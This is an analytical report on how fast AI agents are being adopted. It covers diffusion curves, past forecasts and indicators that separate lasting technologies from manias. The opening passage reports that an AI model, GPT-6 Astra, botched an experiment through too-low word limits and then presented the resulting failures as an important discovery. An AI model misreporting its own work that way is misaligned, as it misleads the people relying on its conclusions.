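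GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in a small experiment on other AI models. It set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A manager who read only the conclusions might have believed the claim.

Epoch's results look much worse than 41.3%, partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They had removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task once agents can do it, agents will always fail the ones that remain. In the follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Although this result is good evidence that Epoch still needs its staff, it does little to show that agents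 are no use to them.

Large finished projects are the best evidence that agents can handle more than small, artificial tasks. Bun is a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of its code to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A programmer writing 1,000 lines a day would have needed almost a year and a half. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, have helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and have designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

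The Bun rewrite was a real job, but a well-defined one for its size. The old program already specified what the new one should do, so the engineer could compare the two. People deciding what a new product should do have no such reference. Anthropic also owns Bun and has good reason to publicise the result. Companies rarely announce the rewrites they have abandoned, so a few successes can show that agents are able to complete very large projects, but not how often they do.

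Companies have often struggled to move agents from demonstration to daily use. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) analysed 138 conference talks given by people who build agents between September 2024 and September 2025. Many teams had expected fast progress after a promising start, then found that their agents were unstable or did not fit with their other software. Some projects failed because the business had no real need for them. Teams increasingly responded by starting agents on simple tasks, testing them thoroughly and giving them more freedom in stages. Today's agents are much better than those in the talks, but a cautious company would still need time to work through the same stages, so its use of agents could lag well behind their test scores.

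## How adoption forecasts are made and how they have fared

Adoption can lag behind test scores, so most forecasters fit a curve to past adoption figures, compare agents with earlier technologies, or ask people what they expect. Fitted curves can be useful a year ahead, but they poorly predict how many people will eventually adopt a technology. Few predictions about agents have reached their target dates, and the best-known one, that 2025 would be the year of agents, was wrong for most kinds of work.

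### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-shaped diffusion curve is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here F(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Adoption grows at a rate of r × F × (1 − F/K). The factor F speeds up growth as more people adopt, and the factor (1 − F/K) slows it down as adoption nears the ceiling.

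The bracketed term has almost no effect early on. At 2% adoption, it equals 0.90 if the ceiling is 20% and 0.975 if the ceiling is 80%, and a slightly higher or lower r would hide the difference.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass separated two reasons for buying something new in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Some people respond to outside influence, such as advertising, and others imitate people who already have the product. In his model,

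new adopters in a period = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

where N is the number of adopters so far, m is the size of the market, p is the strength of outside influence and q is the strength of imitation. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, give the example of a room temperature control unit with a market of 16 million, a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.41. In the first year there are no owners to imitate, so sales are 0.1 × 16 million, or 1.6 million. In the second year, a tenth of the market already owns a unit, so each remaining customer's chance of buying rises from 10% to 14.1%. Sales are 14.1% of the remaining 14.4 million customers, or about 2 million. They peak in the fourth year at about 2.5 million and then fall as fewer potential customers remain.

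Bass tested his model on past sales of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. But the model covers only first purchases, so it cannot show whether customers kept using what they bought. Lilien and colleagues also warn of a "success bias". Forecasters usually borrow p and q from products that succeeded, because little is known about the sales of products that failed. A forecaster who based the adoption of agents on the spread of smartphones, for example, would be assuming that agents will succeed.

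### Three ceilings through the same two points

Early data give little indication of how high adoption will eventually go. For example, Census Bureau figures compiled by Kent Applied show that the share of all US firms using AI of any kind, not just agents, rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

A logistic curve can pass through both points whether the ceiling is 35%, 60% or 95%. With a ceiling of 60%, for instance, the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that have yet to adopt but eventually will was 17.3 to 42.7, or 0.41, at the first point and 24.6 to 35.4, or 0.69, at the second. On a logistic curve this ratio grows by a constant factor, here about 1.84 a year. A year after the second point, the ratio would be 1.28 and 33.7% of firms would be using AI.

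| Ceiling | October 2027 | October 2029 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| 60% | 34% | 49% | 56% |
| 95% | 35% | 59% | 78% |

The three curves give forecasts for 2027 that are within five points of each other, so someone planning next year's training courses could use any of them. Their forecasts for 2031 are 43 points apart, which is too wide a gap for someone deciding whether most firms will need AI inspectors that year.

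The surveys between the two dates don't settle which curve is right. In late April 2026, halfway between them, the three curves give 21.1%, 20.8% and 20.7%. They differ by at most 0.4 points, and the Census Bureau's figure once moved 1.4 points between consecutive surveys. All three are about a point too high for April, because growth was slower in the first half of the period than in the second. The faster growth later on is some evidence against the 35% ceiling, since growth on that curve should have slowed from the start. It could also mean that better models drew in firms that would not have adopted the older ones, in which case no single logistic curve would fit.

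### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

Forecasters normally use a computer to find the curve that best fits all the data, but the estimates still change as more adopters are observed. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations. They found that each time the number of observed adopters grew by 10%, the estimated market size grew by about 5% and the estimated strength of imitation fell by about 10%.

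They then created artificial data that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise, and the same thing happened. In realistic conditions the method could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. The estimated ceiling also tends to be close to the last observation, whatever the true ceiling is. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, likewise warns that logistic curves flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows.

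*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), a study of home solar panels, may be an example. It fitted a logistic curve to 112,086 installations and estimated a ceiling of 118,600, only 6% higher. The researchers concluded that the market was nearly full. They may be right, because their data seem to extend well past the curve's midpoint, but the method also tends to produce a ceiling just above the last observation.

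Forecasters can't correct for this by adding 20%. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the curve rises faster than it levels off or the reverse. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models, with more parameters, on six innovations, the estimates became less stable.

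Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Even if adoption follows the Bass model, no unbiased method can estimate the market size m reliably until roughly m^(2/3) people have adopted. For a market of a million, that is 10,000 people, or 1% of the market. When imitation drives adoption, growth starts so slowly that reaching that number takes about two-thirds of the time until new adoptions peak.

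Passing this threshold does not guarantee a good forecast. The proof assumes that the forecaster sees every adoption as it happens and already knows the strength of imitation. But the Census Bureau's figures come from samples, which adds a lot of noise.

The same researchers tested a related model on seasonal flu. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their predictions of the peak's height were off by more than 50%. When they gave the model the eventual number of cases, almost 90% were within 50%. The speed of growth is fairly easy to estimate from early data, so a forecaster who can get the ceiling from another source can do much better.

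Lilien and colleagues suggest asking potential customers about their long-term plans. When forecasting COVID-19, Baek and colleagues used regions where infections had peaked to estimate total infections in regions where they had not. The closest equivalent for agents would be to use programming, where agents caught on first, as a guide to other work. But lawyers and accountants can't check an agent's work by running tests, so adoption in those professions could have a much lower ceiling.

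### Forecasts that depend on the forecaster's choices

Some forecasters choose important numbers themselves instead of fitting them to data. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses logistic curves to predict how agents will affect jobs, with a growth rate of 0.85 for the regions with the fastest predicted adoption. Fitting a curve to McKinsey's surveys of AI use from 2017 to 2025 gave a rate of only 0.25, and fitting one to the share of job adverts that mention AI gave 0.13. Part of the study's justification for the higher figure is another forecast, Gartner's prediction about agents in business software.

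The forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. A technology that starts at 10% of its ceiling would reach 18% after five years at a rate of 0.13, 28% at 0.25, and 89% at 0.85.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) objects to fixed ceilings because new abilities can create new uses. It replaces the single curve with separate curves for older machine learning, for generative AI and agents, and for more autonomous systems. The objection is reasonable, because the jump in agents' success on freelance projects shows how quickly the set of suitable jobs can grow. But adoption of more autonomous systems has barely begun, so the height of the third curve is a guess.

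Logistic and Bass curves also can't fall, although use of a new product often does. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, Alpay and Alpay (2025) model total use of AI agents as the sum of two groups, people who try them out of curiosity and drift away, and a growing number who find them useful. If 20% of firms try agents at launch and most soon stop, while lasting use grows slowly towards 60%, total use could fall to 13% after eight months and then reach 38% after five years. A forecaster who saw only the first eight months would probably expect agents to disappear. Alpay and Alpay test the model largely on artificial data, so it shows only that such a dip is possible.

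### Why adoption could be slow

A forecaster who doesn't trust a fitted curve can look at how long earlier technologies took to spread. The economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory working much as before.

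The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to abandon a working factory to do this. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half of it two decades later, and the big rise in productivity came in the 1920s.

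Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays more broadly in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies and 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That average is a weak basis for forecasting adoption by American firms in 2031, because it includes many poor countries that adopted late, and Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster.

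Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish three steps, in which AI models improve, developers build useful products on them, and people change their work to use those products. They expect the last step to take decades in important areas, because organisations change slowly and must be careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also point out that AI can have many users who each use it for only a small part of their work.

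The survey evidence fits this view fairly well. Executives who use AI average 1.5 hours a week, and most see no effect on their firms' productivity. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly predict when AI will transform the economy. Half of firms could be using an agent every week by 2031 even if most of their work is still organised as it is now. Similarly, many factories had electric motors long before they changed their layout.

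### Why adoption could be faster

An agent can arrive overnight as an update to software that a firm already uses, whereas an electric motor needed wiring and often a power station nearby. If a company with 100,000 customers adds an agent to its accounting package, all of them could have access by the next morning. Some would never open it, so counting everyone with access would overstate adoption, but trying it would take almost no money or effort.

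Agents can also help install other agents. A coding agent could write the program that connects an invoicing agent to a firm's bank records, a job for which the firm might otherwise wait months for a programmer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without permission, describes how this might become self-reinforcing. Agents make new tools cheaper to create, they act without being asked each time, and some of the tools they create can act too. If each tool leads on average to more than one other, the number of tools grows exponentially.

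The study documents the first two steps but does not measure how often agents' tools create further tools without human involvement. It does not claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. It also notes that growth would eventually run into limits such as computing budgets, employees' attention and a shortage of useful tasks.

The arguments for fast and slow adoption concern different parts of the process. Existing software removes much of the delay in getting an agent, and coding agents may shorten the delay in connecting it. But departments must still agree on who is responsible when the agent pays the wrong supplier. Regular use in one or two tasks could therefore spread much faster than electric motors did, while reorganising around agents takes far longer.

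### How dated forecasts have done

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of US firms using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months | Third quarter of 2023 | Early 2024 | **Wrong**: it grew by 14% |
| Agents would join the workforce and change what companies produce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | **Wrong** for most work, closer in programming |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have revenue of about $16 billion a year | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | **Wrong**: it was about $30 billion |
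| Over 20% of US firms would be using AI within six months | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | **Right**: just over 21% were |
| 40% of business applications would include agents | August 2025 | End of 2026 | **Undecided** |
| Companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 | **Undecided** |
| Agents would need about a decade to work properly | October 2025 | About 2035 | **Undecided** |

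Several people in the industry predicted that 2025 would be the year of agents. The most prominent, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, hedged his prediction, writing that January that the first agents might "join the workforce" during the year and materially change companies' output. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found agents "not yet mainstream" even among developers. In October that year, the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the index's projects. Coding agents became common soon afterwards, so for programmers the prediction was perhaps a year early.

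Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to such claims in October 2025 by telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents. He thought agents still lacked basic abilities, such as learning continually from experience and using a computer well, and that fixing this would take about ten years. Agents have since improved faster than many people would have expected from his remarks, but they still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, which is closer to what Karpathy had in mind. His forecast will be hard to prove wrong, because a breakthrough in either 2028 or 2034 would fall within the decade.

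The revenue forecast is the median from a survey of forecasters by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The forecasters expected rapid growth, but their median was barely half the actual revenue. Forecasters can therefore underestimate revenue in the same year that industry leaders overestimate use. Much of the revenue came from chatbots, so the error does not show that the forecasters underestimated agents.

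Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have the longest record. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the AI use firms told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later. Use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The figures in the table come from TechInformed's report on the paper. EIG, an economic research group, found that expectations began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use did.

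The six-month forecasts were on average within two percentage points of actual use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. An error of two points is more serious when only 4% of firms use AI, as in 2023, than when a fifth do. The forecast from late 2025 was better than assuming no change, which would have missed by three or four points. Firms forecasting six months ahead can take into account software they have already ordered, so this record is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2031.

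Long-range surveys of experts have almost no track record to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call the shortage of resolved forecasts a major weakness of the field. They cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability.

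Both survey questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap does not measure the adoption lag. It is better evidence that experts give very different answers when asked about jobs rather than tasks.

Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents designed for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. That deadline is a few weeks away. Two months before making this prediction, Gartner had expected only about a third of business software to include agents by 2028, according to The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027*. The categories may differ slightly, but moving to a higher figure two years sooner suggests that neither number was very firm. Even if the prediction comes true, it won't show how many customers use the agents.

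### Cancelled projects and rising use

Gartner (2025) cited rising costs, unclear business value and poor control of risks as the reasons for its 40% cancellation forecast. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that most projects at the time were early experiments or demonstrations, driven mainly by hype. Gartner was still using the forecast at an event in Japan in August 2026, as DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reports.

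*New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), a survey by the software company SnapLogic, reports that more than half of companies have given up on such projects because their value was unclear. SnapLogic counted companies, but Gartner's forecast is about projects. If every company had seven projects, each with a 10% chance of cancellation, 52% of companies would have cancelled at least one. The survey result is therefore compatible with a cancellation rate far below the 40% in Gartner's forecast. SnapLogic also sells software for connecting business systems, so it benefits if companies believe that agents fail without it.

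The number of people using agents could grow even if companies cancelled many projects. For example, 100 projects with 20 users each have 2,000 users in all. If companies cancel 45 of those projects and expand the other 55 to 100 users each, the cancellation rate is 45%, high enough to confirm Gartner's forecast, but the number of users rises to 5,500. New projects would add more users.

Companies start pilots partly to find out which ideas to drop. Cheaper agents should lead them to test more doubtful ideas, which could raise the cancellation rate. It would be a bad sign, however, if companies were cancelling projects that had been in daily use for a year or had stopped launching new ones. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to follow a fixed group of projects from their start and record how many people used each one.

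## Which indicators separate durable platforms from manias

A company choosing software can't wait years for a study of agent projects, so it needs indicators that are already visible. British railways and the internet stayed in wide use after a boom, while NFTs and Meta's virtual world have faded so far. Payment by people who wanted to use the technology helped separate the first pair from the second, as did use by other industries, but share prices, press coverage and announced plans did not.

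### Use after the boom

NFTs (non-fungible tokens) are blockchain records that identify the owner of a particular item, often a digital picture. Horizon Worlds is a virtual world that Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened in late 2021 for people wearing its Quest headsets.

The railway figures in the table come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history of the British railway mania of the 1840s. The number of internet users comes from the *Information Economy Report 2005* by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, and the online sales come from the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2000* and *E-commerce 2003 Highlights*. The NFT figures come from the news site FullyCrypto, which reported them from the tracking company DappRadar. The 2022 figure for Horizon Worlds comes from Mollman's *Mark Zuckerberg’s metaverse is getting slammed in internal documents*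 (2022), and the later one comes from Quartz.

| | Near the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Railways: revenue from passengers and goods | £6.1 million (1845) | £12.7 million (1850), £26.4 million (1860) |
| Railways: miles open | 2,441 (1845) | 6,621 (1850), 10,433 (1860) |
| Internet: users worldwide | 388 million (2000) | 876 million (2004) |
| Internet: US online retail sales | $29 billion (2000) | $69 billion (2004) |
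| NFTs: value of trades | $57.2 billion (2022) | $13.7 billion (2024) |
| NFTs: number of sales | 121.7 million (2022) | 49.8 million (2024) |
| Horizon Worlds: monthly users | Under 200,000 (October 2022) | Never above a few hundred thousand (by March 2026) |

Railway investors did badly while railway traffic grew. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that first sold for £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. *Railway mania of the 1860s* sums up British opinion in 1860 as "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." The network kept growing until about 1914.

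UNCTAD counts people as internet users however rarely they go online, so traffic is a useful check on its user counts. Odlyzko estimates in *Bytes and bits* that traffic on the main US networks roughly doubled during 2001, while the industry slumped. Growth in online shopping slowed from 92% in 2000 to about 17% in 2001, but sales never fell.

Monthly NFT trading fell 97% between January and September 2022, according to Carpenter's *The NFT market is in shambles. Here's what could come next* (2022). CryptoCap's *NFTs Are Back* (2025) reports that the number of sales later rose, from 7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 18.1 million in the third. But the number of wallets (accounts) trading NFTs rose by only 29%, and the average sale was about $88, compared with $470 in 2022. Most of the increase therefore came from more frequent trading of cheap items.

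Horizon Worlds never had many users. Meta said in March 2026 that it would remove the program from its headsets, then reversed the decision within days, according to The Shortcut's *Meta is shutting down Horizon Worlds VR* (2026). A phone version also remains available. Roblox and Fortnite are popular without headsets, so the weakness of this one product doesn't show that people dislike virtual worlds.

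### Eight indicators compared

The table pairs railways with Horizon Worlds because the builders of both spent heavily before most customers arrived. It pairs the internet with NFTs because both set off a rush of speculation in new digital businesses.

| Indicator | What it measures | Railways and Horizon Worlds | Internet and NFTs | Could a forecaster have read it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
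| Price run-up | What investors will pay | Railway shares boomed; Horizon had no shares of its own | Both boomed | Yes |
| Media attention | How much people hear about it | High for both | High for both | Yes |
| Announced plans | What suppliers and buyers say they will do | Too optimistic for both | Too optimistic for both | Yes |
| Unsubsidised payment | What users will give up to use it | Large for railways, tiny for Horizon | Large for both, but many NFT buyers hoped to resell | Partly |
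| Retention | Whether users stay | Unrecorded for railways, poor for Horizon | Unrecorded for the internet, apparently poor for NFT art | Only with company records |
| Cost of a given quality | Whether it does a job more cheaply | Railways beat coaches; no clear saving from Horizon | Lower for some shopping; no clear saving from NFTs | Yes, with some judgement |
| Use outside its own industry | Whether other trades need it | Wide for railways, narrow for Horizon | Wide for the internet, narrow for NFTs | Mostly |
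| Spending on changes in work | Whether users reorganise around it | Large for railways, little for Horizon | Large for the internet, little for NFTs | **Mostly hindsight** |

Use after the crash sorts the four episodes perfectly, but only hindsight supplies it.

### Prices, headlines and plans

Investors do not always lose money after a price run-up. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, that was wildly speculative but still profitable. Meta's share price is a poor test of Horizon Worlds. It fell by more than 60% in the year to October 2022, but competition from TikTok and new iPhone privacy rules were also hurting Meta's advertising business.

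Newspapers had a financial interest in the railway boom. By late 1845 railway companies were buying so many adverts that the backers of a new London paper, the *Daily News*, seem to have planned on the income continuing. The adverts dried up soon afterwards. Coverage in papers that rely on promoters' adverts reflects how much money the promoters have to spend, so it is hardly independent evidence of demand.

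Plans were too optimistic in every case. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, and companies never built about a third of it. Meta wanted 500,000 monthly users for Horizon Worlds by the end of 2022, then lowered the target to 280,000. A supplier's spending is not a sign of demand either. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, had lost nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026).

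Comparing plans with current use can still warn investors. If companies had built every approved line, Britain would have had about 11,400 miles of railway. To earn as much per mile as in 1845, that network would have needed revenue of nearly £29 million a year, almost five times the 1845 total. Railways had not reached that figure by 1860. Odlyzko argues that investors had enough trustworthy information at the time to see that demand would fall short.

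Telecoms companies made a similar mistake. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* pointed out that internet traffic was doubling every year, not every three or four months as people commonly claimed. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, so a company that built for that rate would have had eight times the capacity it needed after one. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes the telecoms crash to investors realising that capacity far exceeded traffic. Anyone who knew the true growth rate could have predicted both a crash and much more internet use.

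### Payment for use

Spending by people who want to use a product rather than resell it is a good indication of whether they value it. Railway customers paid £6.1 million in 1845 to travel or move goods, and hardly any could have hoped to resell the journey at a profit. Horizon Worlds had taken about $10,000 in payments inside its worlds by October 2022, about a year after its launch.

NFTs are a harder case. Trades in 2022 were worth about twice what Americans spent at online shops in 2000, but many buyers were hoping to resell at a higher price. When they stopped expecting prices to rise, they had little reason to buy. Some of the trades were also fake. *Correlations versus noise in the NFT market* (2024) lists wash trading, in which traders sell to themselves to create the appearance of demand, among the market's manipulative practices.

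Online sales in 2000 were also ambiguous evidence of demand, because some internet shops were using investors' money to sell below cost. Sales grew to $45 billion in 2002 even though investors had become much less willing to fund these shops. That growth is far better evidence that shoppers wanted the service, but it wasn't available until after the crash.

### Users who stay and users from elsewhere

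Most Horizon Worlds users did not come back after the first month. This would have been an excellent early warning, but outsiders learned of it only because the Wall Street Journal reported on Meta's internal documents. FullyCrypto's *Art NFT Trading Volume Shrinks by Over 90%* reports that the number of people trading art NFTs fell from over 500,000 in 2022 to 19,575 in the first quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure may cover a longer period, so the true fall could be smaller.

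Nobody tracked individual railway passengers in the 1840s, and UNCTAD's yearly totals don't show whether individual internet users stayed. But about 63% of North Americans were online by 2004, which suggests that many did. If most newcomers had left within a month, the supply of new people would soon have run out. Retention may be the best of the eight indicators, but these episodes can't prove it, because the only direct evidence comes from the technologies that faded.

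Use by other industries was easier to see. British railways earned £2.2 million from carrying goods in 1845 and £7.7 million in 1852, when goods first brought in more than passengers. In the United States, travel agencies and booking services took 24% of their revenue online in 2000. NFTs spread much less to other industries. The Block's *2026 NFTs & Gaming Outlook* (2025) describes how Pudgy Penguins, a collection of cartoon NFTs, became a toy brand sold at Walmart. Children can play with the toys without using a blockchain, and the cheapest Pudgy Penguins NFT lost about 75% of its value in 2025.

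A forecaster in 2000 could have misread the business figures, however. American manufacturers sold $777 billion of goods electronically that year, or 18% of their total. Most of those sales went through electronic ordering networks that companies had used since long before the web. Among the factories that responded to the survey, those that took orders mainly over the internet accounted for only 5% of electronic sales. The Census Bureau didn't publish these details until 2002, well after the crash.

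Changes in how people work take longest to appear. Coal merchants set up yards beside railway stations, and retailers built warehouses for online orders. The number of US broadband subscribers rose from 12.8 million in 2001 to 37.9 million in 2004, so households and businesses were paying for faster connections during the dot-com slump. Meta hoped Horizon Worlds users would build worlds, but fewer than 1% were doing so. NFT businesses moved away from NFTs. Zora, a platform where artists had made them, began dropping them in 2025, and the biggest marketplaces put more effort into trading other kinds of token.

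### When good signs mislead

Suppliers can create demand for their own products by funding their customers, as a chip maker does if it invests in a company that buys its chips. In the late 1990s, makers of telecoms equipment lent money to new telephone companies, which used it to buy the equipment. If a telephone company went bankrupt before repaying the loan, its supplier had in effect given the equipment away. Companies in the same boom can also buy from each other, so that all of them report growing sales to outside customers. Checking where the customers' money came from can reveal either problem.

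Rewards have a similar effect on usage figures. Magic Eden, an NFT marketplace, gave traders its own tokens, which brought bursts of activity but did not stop the decline. Employers can also inflate figures by requiring use. If a company requires 1,000 employees to open an agent every week, it will report 1,000 weekly users whether or not the agent helps them. Use beyond the required minimum, or after the requirement ends, would be better evidence that the agent is useful.

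A forecaster has to wait for the novelty to wear off before counting users. A count taken in the first month of Horizon Worlds would have included many people who soon left.

### When bad signs mislead

Useful technologies can also look weak for years. Online shops had 0.9% of US retail sales in 2000 and only 1.9% in 2004. Anyone who waited for a large market share would have dismissed online shopping throughout the slump. American factory owners were similarly slow to adopt electric motors.

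A falling average can be a false alarm when total use is growing. Railway revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 because companies were opening lines faster than traffic grew. It returned to its 1845 level by 1856. Similarly, if an agent company signed up many small customers, its average use per customer would fall even if no existing customer used the product less.

A faded technology can also keep a profitable niche. The Block estimates that marketplaces using NFTs to trade Pokémon cards earned about $107 million in 2025. More than half of the activity was people paying for a random card, as in a lottery, so these earnings are poor evidence that NFTs will become widely useful.

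### The indicators for agents in late 2026

| Indicator | Programming | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Price run-up | AI as a whole scored 8 out of 8 for bubble risk in October 2025 | The same score applies |
| Media attention | Gartner put AI agents at the peak of expectations | A Super Bowl advert promoted an imitation of OpenClaw |
| Announced plans | No separate figure | Over 60% of organisations expected to deploy agents of some kind within two years |
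| Unsubsidised payment | Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February, partly from cut-price subscriptions | Customer support's share of AI spending on Ramp cards rose from 0.8% to 13.3% in four months |
| Retention | Microsoft followed new users for only two weeks | No good figures; OpenClaw's downloads recovered after its costs rose |
| Cost of a given quality | One engineer and Claude rewrote Bun, a very large program, in 11 days | The best agent's success rate on freelance projects, some of them coding, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% |
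| Use outside its own industry | Managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software | No other field made up more than a few percent of agents' actions on Anthropic's models |
| Spending on changes in work | Nearly a third of organisations built some software with agents instead of buying it | 46% of executives had trouble putting saved time to use |

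Payment, cost and changes in work all suggest that the use of agents in programming will last. The main missing evidence is on retention, because nobody has published how many programmers still use an agent a year after starting. Payment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic discounts its subscriptions, which makes coding agents today more like online shops in 2000 than railways in 1845. Much of the spending also comes from technology companies, some of which are building tools for other people's agents.

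The indicators are mixed for other work. Agents have become much better at freelance projects, but they do little of the work in most fields, and many companies have yet to turn saved time into profit. Adoption could be starting slowly, as online shopping did, or it could stay low because agents' work in fields such as law is harder to check. The growth in spending on customer support suggests a slow start, but a few large customers could account for it. If the spending spreads to hundreds of ordinary firms over the next year and continues at full price, the case that adoption will stay low will be much weaker.

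### Eight indicators and four episodes

Four episodes are too few to establish which indicators work. There are six ways to pick two technologies out of four, so an indicator that picked two at random would have a one-in-six chance of choosing the two that lasted. If we tried eight such indicators, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would get all four right is about 77%. We also chose the indicators and the episodes knowing how the episodes had turned out.

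The technologies also differed in age. By 1845, British trains had carried paying passengers between cities for 15 years. Horizon Worlds was a year old when its poor retention became public. How long people have paid to use a technology may predict its survival better than anything in the table. Coding agents have had large numbers of paying customers for only about two years.

Payment for use, retention and use by other industries are plausible indicators because people who find something useful tend to pay for it, keep it and tell others. Since usefulness drives all three, a forecaster should count them largely as one sign. If that sign had a likelihood ratio of 2, it would raise a 45% chance of lasting use to about 62%. A ratio of 20 would raise it to 94%, which is more confidence than four selected episodes can justify. For agents outside programming, where the evidence is mixed and retention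 figures are missing, a ratio close to 1 is more reasonable.

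## When to pay for safety if adoption is uncertain

Nobody knows yet whether people will keep using agents outside programming, but companies and governments must decide now how much to spend on making agents safe. If they wait for better evidence, many people may depend on agents before the protections are ready, but if they spend now, they may waste much of the money should people stop using agents. The best time to pay for a protection depends largely on how long it takes to build, though some protections are necessary even if few people use agents.

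### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a general form of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). OpenClaw's developers had a smaller version of this problem when they restricted what the agent could access and broke tasks that users relied on.

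Genus and Stirling list Collingridge's remedies for this problem, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and limiting how entrenched any one technology becomes. A company that uses agents could follow this advice by making sure it can replace one agent with another and by keeping some staff who can do the work themselves.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that rich countries have often escaped the dilemma. A new factory process may release a pollutant that chemists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait to find out what it does. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but competent organisations run them from a fairly small number of sites and can build in several layers of protection. Control has been harder when the harm works in a new way, depends on how people respond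 to the technology, or comes from broad and loosely defined abilities.

Agents have features from both lists. An agent that leaks passwords causes a familiar kind of harm, and security engineers know how to limit its access. Few companies train the most capable models, so inspectors would have few sites to visit. But anyone can install an agent and give it almost any job, and nobody has long experience with thousands of agents working together.

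### What waiting is worth

Environmental policy involves a similar choice when a step can't be undone, such as building on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the chance to learn more before taking such a step has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

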